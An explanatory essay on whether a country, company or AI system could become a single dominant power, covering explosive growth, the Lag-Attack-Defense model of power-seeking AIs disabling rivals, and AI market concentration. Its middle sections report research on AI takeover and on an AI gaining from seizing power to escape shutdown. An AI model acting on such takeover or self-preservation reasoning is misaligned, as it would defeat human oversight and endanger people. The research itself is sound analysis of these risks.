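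Today countries at the technological frontier grow roughly exponentially, so their relative sizes stay the same. AI that could do all human work, including physical work, might change this. A country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up. Forethought describes this with the hyperbola

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *kY*, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that one country starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, growing at 3% and 2% a year. After 30 years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one, and after 33 years it is about 50 times the size. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

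Trade weakens the argument. Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so if the United States had 25% of world output and the rest of the world traded among themselves, the rest would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. The US and its allies together already have more than half, and Forethought thinks the US could get there alone by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the essay estimates that a comparable rise would give the US about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be 73%. Even then, the lead might not last, since other countries copied Britain's industry and some overtook it.

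No country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to build the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML sells. Forethought replies that if cutting off trade reduced everyone's output by two thirds, the US would still have more than half of world output. If economies were doubling every year or faster, it would recover quickly. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

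Forethought thinks the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest is that others would copy its technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the US richer. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is one in which the US and its allies act as a bloc and extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make the effort.

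A bloc that won this way might not stay together. Suppose that 100 people each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Fear of a later split might stop anyone from forming the first bloc. Forethought answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from splitting off.

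The essay also argues that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world but probably wouldn't. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth roughly $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would need about nine doublings before rivals caught up in AI, so a nine-month lead would require factories and robots that doubled every month. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level. In a later note, it called the company's success more plausible than it had first thought, because the relevant AI is the much stronger kind that might exist after rapid self-improvement. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening.

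Growth on Earth would eventually slow as technology approached its limits, and other countries would catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could keep its economic lead by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their economies, a country with 90% of world output at the time would keep 90% of that energy even after everyone else had the same technology.

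## Whether a leader could disable its rivals before they can defend

Outgrowing the rest of the world would take years. A leader might become dominant sooner by attacking its rivals while they are too weak to resist, for example by breaking into their data centres and corrupting their AI systems. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and now appears in arguments that the United States should build advanced AI before China does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that these arguments assume some AI technology could give a superpower such an advantage.

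### Bostrom's account of the first mover

Bostrom argued that a modest head start could be enough. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If a second project starts six months later, the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

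The leader would still have to choose to use its advantage. The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) quotes Bostrom's list of things that might stop a human organisation from doing so. People may have limited ambitions, follow rules that don't aim for the best possible result, be unsure of the facts or fail to coordinate. Bostrom thought these would restrain an AI less. The United States didn't use its four-year nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom's restraints could explain this, but Wu argues that the gap between the two countries was too small to give either one control.

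Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He also describes the opposing view that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and no project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Wu argues that rivals don't need to match the leader, because building a defense that can block a takeover usually takes less time than preparing one.

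### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this into a comparison of times. Their paper still seems to exist only as a draft posted for comments. It describes two AI systems that seek power and act on their own, and it uses four durations:

- Takeoff time, *T*, runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag, *L*, is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
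- Attack time, *A*, is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, *D*, is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers any rival that hasn't finished its defence, and a finished defence always works. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at time *T* + *A* and the follower's defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore becomes the only power if

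*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or *A* < *L* + *D*.

If both AIs take equally long to take off, it doesn't matter whether that is a week or ten years, because it delays the leader's attack and the follower's defence by the same amount. If the follower is four months behind and needs two months to build a defence, any attack that takes less than six months succeeds. To survive, the follower has to be more than four months faster at defending than the leader is at attacking. A leader whose attack takes five months can delay it by less than a month before the follower is safe, so if it intends to strike, it has a reason to do so at once.

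Suppose that attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins by one day. If scarce resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days, the defence would be ready after 51 + 75 = 126, and the follower would survive. More generally, if both take *k* times as long, the leader wins when

*k*(*A* − *D*) < *L*.

Slowing the AIs down can save the follower only if attack takes longer than defence. Speeding them up helps the leader. If AIs could plan and carry out an attack or a defence in hours, but the follower's lag still depended on when each developer finished training its model, almost any lag would be long enough for the leader to win.

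### Two ways to estimate the chance of a single power

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. The leader is certain to win if either the defence or the lag lasts longer than the attack. In their first example, someone expects a lag of months, an attack of days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack.

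| Order, longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |

The probabilities of the four cases in which the leader is certain to win add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on its chance of winning, because it might also win in the other two cases. The lag is the longest duration in cases that account for 0.90 of that 0.92, so the result comes mostly from the assumption that lags last months and attacks last days.

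The other method gives each duration a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

| Lag (mean, standard deviation) | Attack | Defence | Probability of a single power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 3 | 6, 1 | 3, 1 | about 1 |
| 15, 3 | 30, 3 | 3, 1 | about 0.003 |

In the second row, lag plus defence minus attack has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if this quantity is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The leader's chance depends heavily on the inputs. If the mean attack time were 18 instead of 30, the leader would have an even chance. If the mean stayed at 30 but its standard deviation were 10, to reflect how little anyone knows, the leader's chance would be about 13%.

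How long an attack takes depends partly on the weapon. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are thinking mainly of cyberattacks, and they cite research suggesting that cyberattackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, the two flaws are probably different, so the attacker can still use the one it found.

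An attacker's edge from knowing flaws that the defender has missed can disappear if both sides search hard enough. Suppose the software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is 100*q*(1 − *q*), which is about 1 when *q* is 1%, 25 when it is 50%, and 0.1 when it is 99.9%. If AI let both sides find nearly every flaw, it could favour the defender. Developers could also use AI to find and fix flaws before takeoff, which would give the defender a head start.

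### Whether the leader would choose to attack

So far the leader attacks automatically. In a second version of the model, it compares the value of winning (*V*), of attacking and failing (*F*), and of leaving the rival alone (*N*). If its chance of success is *p*, it attacks when

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

If a leader values winning at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 20, it attacks when its chance of success is above 25%. If retaliation or lost trade cut the value of failure to −20, it would need a chance above 50%. If failure were no worse than peace, any chance would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect most such AIs to value victory far more than peace, so they expect leaders to attack unless failure would leave them much worse off. They also expect followers to defend themselves even when a defence will probably come too late, because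 an undefended follower loses everything if the attack comes.

Fear can also make a first strike attractive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that humans might shut down, but the same formula fits a power that a rival might disable. Suppose the AI earns one unit of reward per period, values each period at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period. Living with that risk is worth

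1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50 units.

In Saklakov's model, removing the threat of shutdown would be worth 99 to the AI, compared with about 50 for leaving things alone. The AI would therefore gain from a takeover if carrying it out used up less than about 49 of that value. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the AI would need at least a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. With no risk of shutdown, leaving things alone would be worth 100, and the AI would have no reason to strike.

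### Uncertainty about who leads, and many rivals

An AI might not know whether it is ahead of its rival. Suppose it is sure that the two are six months apart but thinks it equally likely to be the leader or the follower, and that attack takes two months and defence three. As the leader, it would win easily by attacking. As the follower, it would attack too late to beat the rival's defence, and the rival might strike first. Attacking therefore gives it at most a one-half chance of winning if the rival defends, and the risk of being attacked while undefended makes defence more attractive. Secrecy can discourage an attack as well as help it, because a leader that can't see its rivals' progress is less sure that it is leading.

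Each additional rival makes it harder for an attacker to become the only power. The attacker has to beat every rival before that rival's defence is ready, so the one closest behind can be enough to stop it. If the attacker had a 90% chance against each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating them all would be about 35%. More competitors also tend to leave smaller gaps between one developer and the next, which gives the attacker less time.

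The attacker must also divide its resources. Suppose that one attack takes 10 days, the lag is 30 days, defence takes 5 days, and attack time rises in proportion to the number of targets. The leader could disable three rivals in 30 days, before their defences were ready on day 35, but four would take 40 days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a defender doesn't face this problem, because one completed defence works against every attacker. A defence is therefore more useful when there are more potential attackers.

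These advantages shrink if the rivals resemble one another. Ten AI systems that run on the same software might all share a flaw, so attacking ten could take little longer than attacking one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour variety among AI systems, though they warn that this could make it harder to align them all with human interests.

### What happens when the assumptions change

If the leader's takeoff takes *T*₁ and the follower's takes *T*₂, the leader wins when

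*A* < *L* + *D* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁).

A leader's advantage depends on how long each developer's takeoff lasts as well as when it starts. A follower that starts four months late but copies the leader's methods and completes takeoff three months faster finishes only one month behind. Similarly, if a careful developer spent longer making its AI safe, a careless one that started later might be ready to attack first.

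The model also assumes that a successful attack is permanent. A company could restore deleted models from backups, and a government could rebuild a data centre. If an attack delayed its victim by only a few months, the leader would have to strike again, against a rival that knew what to expect. Governments with nuclear weapons might also retaliate. The model leaves these governments out because it covers conflicts among AI systems, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war. They also assume that the AIs can't avoid a fight by bargaining.

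Nor would the outcome of an attack be certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving the leader a probability of success such as

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the resources, such as compute, that the leader and follower put into the conflict, and *m* measures how strongly the result favours the better-equipped side. If *m* is 1, a leader with twice the follower's resources wins 67% of the time, and one with 16 times as much wins 94%. The speed and shape of takeoff then matter again, as Bostrom thought, because they affect how far ahead the leader is when it attacks.

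A leader could also outgrow its rivals and build up its armed forces before threatening anyone. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that within a decade at most the leader could outproduce everyone else, building millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. An American-led coalition routed Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

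AI would have to speed up military progress 60-fold for a four-month lead to equal 20 years of ordinary progress, and the leader would still need time to build the weapons. Even a leader that defeated a rival in battle might not gain control of it. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

### When absolute power is out of reach

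Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's leader attacks because victory is worth so much to it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines when we can expect an AI to want power if we know nothing about its goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, it can bring about. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that keeps all its options and adds new ones.

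Most real choices give up some options to gain others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4 and leaves the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first position, because it can then be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of that outcome instead of 1 in 9. Neither position is simply more powerful, and we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

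Unlike lesser degrees of power, near-absolute power includes almost every option that any other position offers. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expected to do very well or seeking it had very large downsides. But in a complex multipolar world, where no one can hope to gain such power and seeking it is risky, we can predict little about what an AI will do from the fact that power is useful.

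A leader is most likely to be tempted to attack during a short period when it could defeat everyone. If it faces many well-defended rivals, disabling one of them would leave it far from absolute power and might turn the others against it. But Tarsney's argument is about AIs whose goals are unknown. A government that built an AI to dominate its rivals would have given that AI a reason to attack.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If two AIs want compatible things, both may be able to get them, and neither would gain much from disabling the other except safety from a future attack.

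## Increasing returns, network effects and data as causes of monopoly

A company can become a monopoly without attacking its rivals if customers stop buying from them. This tends to happen in industries with increasing returns, where growing larger makes further growth cheaper or easier. A large AI company can spread the cost of training a model over more sales. Its product may also become more useful as more people adopt it, or improve as the company learns from its customers' data.

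In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many platform markets started with one pioneer, went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses, and ended with one or a few very profitable survivors. Investors accepted the losses because each hoped to own a survivor.

### Fixed costs

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose that a developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training, that serving a million tokens costs $1, and that customers buy 10,000 trillion tokens a year. If one company sells them all, training adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens, and the average cost is $2. If two companies each train a model and sell half the tokens, the average cost is $3. With *n* equal suppliers it is

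*c* + *nF*/*Q*,

where *c* is the cost of serving a million tokens, *F* the cost of training and *Q* the number of tokens sold, in millions. Economists call a market like this, in which one supplier can meet the whole demand more cheaply than several, a natural monopoly.

Lower costs don't guarantee that only one supplier survives. Once both companies have trained their models, each gains from any sale above $1. If they undercut each other until the price is $1, both lose $10 billion a year, and one may decide not to train another model. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in 2024, when the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. If the companies kept the price at *p* instead, the number that could cover their costs would be at most

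(*p* − *c*)*Q*/*F*.

At $5 per million tokens, there would be room for four.

Spending on computing power for frontier models roughly tripled each year for 15 years, according to research that Korinek and Vipra cite. If training costs kept tripling while the revenue left after running costs only doubled each year, a market with room for four suppliers would have room for only one after two years. If that revenue tripled too, there would still be room for four. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or revenue will grow faster.

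Differences between products can make a second supplier worth its cost. In the example, the second model adds $10 billion a year in costs. Its customers buy half the tokens, so they would have to value it at $2 more per million tokens than the first. But one company could sell both models. Adapting a trained model to a new use costs much less than training one from scratch, so a rival needs an advantage that the leader can't cheaply copy.

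Governments could also fund their own AI developers to avoid depending on a foreign monopoly. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for its chip industry in 2022, the European Union set aside €43 billion the next year, and China's latest chip fund has $47.5 billion. Any of them could afford a national AI developer at $10 billion a year. If that cost tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over four years, and few governments could keep up. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth in costs to slow as training takes up a larger share of the economy. Until costs get that high, they are more likely to leave one AI company in each major power than one in the whole world.

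### Network effects and lock-in

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges, because a railway gains more from a gauge that connecting railways also use. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive before there is a rule about which side to drive on. Drivers choose at random at first, until one side happens to get far enough ahead that everyone joins it.

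He developed the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Each new buyer is equally likely to prefer A or B. Suppose buyers value their favourite 2.5 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds one unit to a technology's value. Once A is three adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A.

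| Buyer | Prefers | Chooses | Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | A | A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| 5 | B | B | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 6 | A | A | 4 | 2 | 83% |
| 7 | A | A | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| 8 | B | A | 6 | 2 | 100% |

If A is *x* adopters ahead and neither side has won yet, A's chance of winning is (*x* + 3)/6. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online analysis, describes adoption as a random walk between two barriers. The walk always reaches one of them, but which one depends on chance. If the three buyers who prefer B had arrived first, the other five would also have chosen B.

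The winning technology may not be the better one, and a modest subsidy can't reverse the outcome. If technology A were 100 adopters ahead, technology B would need a subsidy of more than 97.5 units to attract even the buyers who prefer it.

Lock-in happens sooner when the network effect is stronger. The average number of buyers it takes is the square of the lead required, so in this example, where the required lead is three, it takes nine. If each earlier adopter added only 0.1 units, a technology would need a lead of about 25, and lock-in would take more than 600 buyers on average. If earlier adopters added nothing, lock-in would never happen.

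Korinek and Vipra think network effects are much weaker for AI models than for online platforms, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, AI customers can switch from their first choice, and a company that starts late can cut its prices, which nobody in that model can do. Network effects could become stronger if AI models turned into platforms. Within a year of being allowed to build their own versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's customers had made more than 100,000, some of them connected to other companies' services. The more people used ChatGPT, the more reason other companies would have to build for it.

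### Learning from customers

In a data flywheel, more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish between learning from all customers' data to improve the product for everyone and learning from one customer's data to improve it for that customer. An AI assistant that remembers a lawyer's past cases gives that lawyer a reason to stay, but those memories don't help the company attract new lawyers.

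In Hagiu and Wright's model, a company's advantage depends on

- the shape of the learning curve
- whether one company learns faster than another
- how much data each company already has
- what customers believe.

The shape of the curve matters because the value of extra data falls. Suppose that data can add up to 10 points to a product's quality, and that a company with *D* million conversations has gained

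10*D* / (*D* + *K*),

where *K* is the number of conversations, in millions, that it takes to get half of the possible gain. The leader has 100 million conversations and its rival has 50 million.

| *K* | Leader's gain | Rival's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | 9.80 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Having twice as much data gives a company little advantage if a small amount is enough to learn nearly everything, or if both companies still have almost everything to learn. The advantage is largest between these extremes. If *K* is 100 and the companies split the next 100 million conversations equally, the gap falls from 1.67 points to 1. The leader would need about two thirds of the new conversations to keep the gap from shrinking. Korinek and Vipra cite a similar result by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can favour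 the company that is behind if the returns to data fall quickly enough.

The rival might also learn faster. If it needed only 50 million conversations for half of the possible gain, it would already match the leader. But customers who expect everyone else to choose the leader may choose it too, and so give it the data that makes it better. *Data-enabled learning*, a separate article by Hagiu and Wright, concludes that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

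AI developers can also replace some user data with synthetic data, which AI models produce. Korinek and Vipra treat this as substituting computing power for data, which would weaken the flywheel. They also say that user data isn't the main source of improvement in AI models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues the opposite. In its model, a market tends toward natural monopoly when the flywheel is strong enough relative to how fast data loses its value. The paper claims that AI markets were competitive when developers trained on fixed public datasets, and that human feedback and synthetic data are now pushing them past that threshold.

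Synthetic data helps companies with few customers if anyone with enough chips can make it well. If the best model makes the best data, synthetic data helps the leader, but the advantage comes from having the best model rather than the most users. A rival could reduce that advantage by distilling the leader's model.

Some companies have a data advantage that doesn't come from users of their AI models. Google can train on YouTube videos, Meta on Facebook and Instagram posts, and xAI on posts from X. Public data is also getting harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a study in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collection software. Companies in other industries also own useful data, such as manufacturers' production records, and can use it to adapt whichever model they choose.

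### How AI customers have behaved

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including those used in Microsoft products, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, compared with 7% for Google. Less than a year later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. In head-to-head comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. xAI had one of the three top-ranked models 17 months after it was founded. OpenAI still had far more users, even though its models had lost their technical lead.

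OpenAI's lead in sales has since narrowed. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) put OpenAI only slightly ahead. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and an earlier report had put OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August. If these figures are even roughly right, OpenAI's early start has not locked in the market, though they would also fit a market that is narrowing to two leaders.

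*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them existed.

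The market was much more concentrated within particular uses. Demirer and colleagues' figures put the effective number of suppliers, a measure like Taagepera's effective number of polities, at about 1.25 for translation and between two and three for many other uses, including programming and health. The market as a whole was less concentrated because different companies led in different uses.

Customers may still switch less easily than the changes in market share suggest. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while other companies' main models lost little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed mostly to attract new usage. In a growing market, a newcomer can overtake the leader without taking any of its customers. If total usage doubled and one newcomer won all the growth, a former monopolist's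 share would fall to 50% even if it kept every customer. Market shares could therefore settle once growth slows.

Customers who use several suppliers can more easily leave any one of them. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that many apps on OpenRouter used more than one model. Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaces that early study, also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of Azure firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to a single model. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so many of the firms using two models probably had only one supplier. OpenRouter's data probably overstate how common it is to use several suppliers, because the service attracts startups and programmers who want to switch easily.

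Price alone doesn't decide which models people use. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet their share of usage on OpenRouter, which rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, was back to 25% by December. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cut its price by 10% would gain only about 12% more usage in the short run. If customers cared only about price, the cheapest host would take nearly all of the usage. Speed and reliability also vary between hosts, and trust may matter too. Low prices are therefore less effective, both for a new supplier trying to win customers and for a large supplier trying to drive out small ones.

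*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that customers who gain little from AI will choose cheap open models, while those who gain a lot will keep paying for the best closed ones. Customers in between might use both, so the closed suppliers should cut prices for them. Such a market could support several suppliers even if one model were clearly the best.

### Chips and data centres

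The market for the chips that run AI models is far more concentrated than the market for the models. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use. A few companies also have near-monopolies in other stages of chip production, such as making the machines that print the chips.

These positions may last longer than a lead in AI models. A company can download an open-weight model and start selling access to it within days, but a chip factory takes years to build and needs skilled staff and specialised machines. Nvidia also benefits from a network effect of the kind Arthur studied. Much AI software runs on its CUDA platform, which gives developers a reason to buy Nvidia chips and software makers a reason to keep supporting them.

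Competition among models may even strengthen the chip suppliers, because every company that hosts models needs chips. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025.

A large market share doesn't prove that a company can raise its prices or exclude its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become concentrated because its most efficient firms win customers. How dominant a company looks can also depend on how broadly one defines the market. Google trains models on chips of its own design, which the 98% figure leaves out because they aren't GPUs. Amazon and Microsoft have also been developing their own chips.

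Data centres are less concentrated than chips, but their owners also compete with their customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud services, invest in AI developers and build models themselves. In 2024 Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI while developing rival models. Anthropic's models, by contrast, were available on all three services by December 2025. If the cloud companies kept most of their computing power for their own models, independent developers could run short even if their models were better.

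A chip supplier that sells to everyone helps keep many AI developers in business. The risk of a single power rises if the supplier, or the government that regulates it, decides who can buy. No country can yet control alone who buys the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Each of these countries could disrupt the supply, but would also cut off its own. A country that had every stage of production within its borders could deny chips to its rivals and still have enough for itself.

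## How long leading firms last, and how governments limit them

Increasing returns can give one company most of a market, but companies in that position have often lost it. Some missed a new technology or let rivals copy their products. Others became so powerful that a government broke them up or took them over. To become the only power, a company would have to avoid all of these outcomes.

### How dominance ends

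Kodak made most of its money from film, and its main strengths were chemical factories and a network of shops that sold and developed its film. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975. Digital photography needed neither the factories nor the shops, so as it spread, most of what Kodak owned lost its value. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

A company in Kodak's position has a reason to move slowly. Suppose that film earns it 100 a year and that digital cameras would earn any seller 120 a year. A newcomer would gain the full 120, but the film company would gain only 20, because it would lose its earnings from film. If the launch cost the equivalent of 50 a year, only the newcomer would go ahead. Economists call this the replacement effect.

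But if the leader expects someone else to launch anyway, it expects to lose the 100 whatever it does, so it has as much to gain from the new product as the newcomer does. It may even have more to gain. If a monopolist earns 100 and two competitors would earn 40 each, the monopolist loses 60 when a newcomer enters, and the newcomer gains only 40. The monopolist can therefore afford to pay more for a key patent, or for the newcomer itself.

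AI developers mostly behave like a leader that expects a rival. They release a better model every few months, even though it takes customers from their previous one, because otherwise another company would take those customers. That makes them less likely to fall the way Kodak did. If its rivals dropped far behind, a leader could safely slow down, which would give the others more time to catch up.

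Leaders can also let rivals in by accident. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel, and both suppliers could sell to others. Compaq and many other companies soon made compatible machines, and IBM eventually left the business.

Economists have long disagreed about how common such falls are. Joseph Schumpeter thought that new products and methods keep displacing leading firms. The business historian Alfred Chandler pointed to companies that were the first to build large factories and sales networks and then led for generations.

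A large lead can last for decades by chance, so a long stay at the top doesn't show that a firm has any advantage besides its size. Suppose that a leader with no other advantage has 40% of a market and its closest rival has 30%, and that the gap moves up or down at random by about 3 percentage points a year. The rival then has an even chance of overtaking the leader within about 24 years. If the gap started at 20 points, the rival would need about 98 years to have an even chance.

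Concentration also doesn't show how long leading firms last. The four largest firms in an industry could raise their combined share from 40% to 80% while all four places went to new firms. The AI frontier in 2026 is somewhat like this, with few companies and frequent changes of leader.

### Changes of lead at the AI frontier

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to mid-2026. The median leading model stayed in front for about seven weeks.

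If every leading model had the same chance of losing its place each week, a median lead of seven weeks would mean a weekly chance of about 9%. Only about one model in 170 would then keep its lead for a year. GPT-4's long lead probably belongs to a different period, when far fewer companies could train a comparable model.

The lead was still changing hands in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate scorecard.

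These changes are between models, and the new leading model can come from the same company as the old one. If three companies were equally likely to produce the next leading model, a third of the changes would leave the same company in front. On average, a company would then lead for one and a half times as long as a model.

Customers can be quicker to drop a model than to drop the company that made it. Vercel, a software company that runs a service similar to OpenRouter, found that a typical model's usage peaks within four weeks of launch and that models have a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. But Anthropic made all four of the most widely used paid models, including one from an older generation than the other three. Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, can switch more easily than most.

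The number of companies that can reach the frontier also matters. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, a 2026 newsletter post, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling away while Meta and xAI fell behind. It predicts that cybersecurity will help the two leaders, because if attackers use the best model to break into a bank, the bank needs one at least as good, and neither side can settle for a cheaper one. The post also cites the economist Jason Furman, who thought the frontier had become fiercely competitive while many other industries had consolidated. Google's return to the top of a major scorecard later that year supports Furman, at least on whether a third company could keep up.

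Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend on the test. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, shows Chinese models lagging by an average of seven months.

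### What turnover says about a company that could block entry

The lead had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026. This would have happened whether leads will always shrink or will shrink only until AI systems do most AI research and then grow, so the record can't show which is true.

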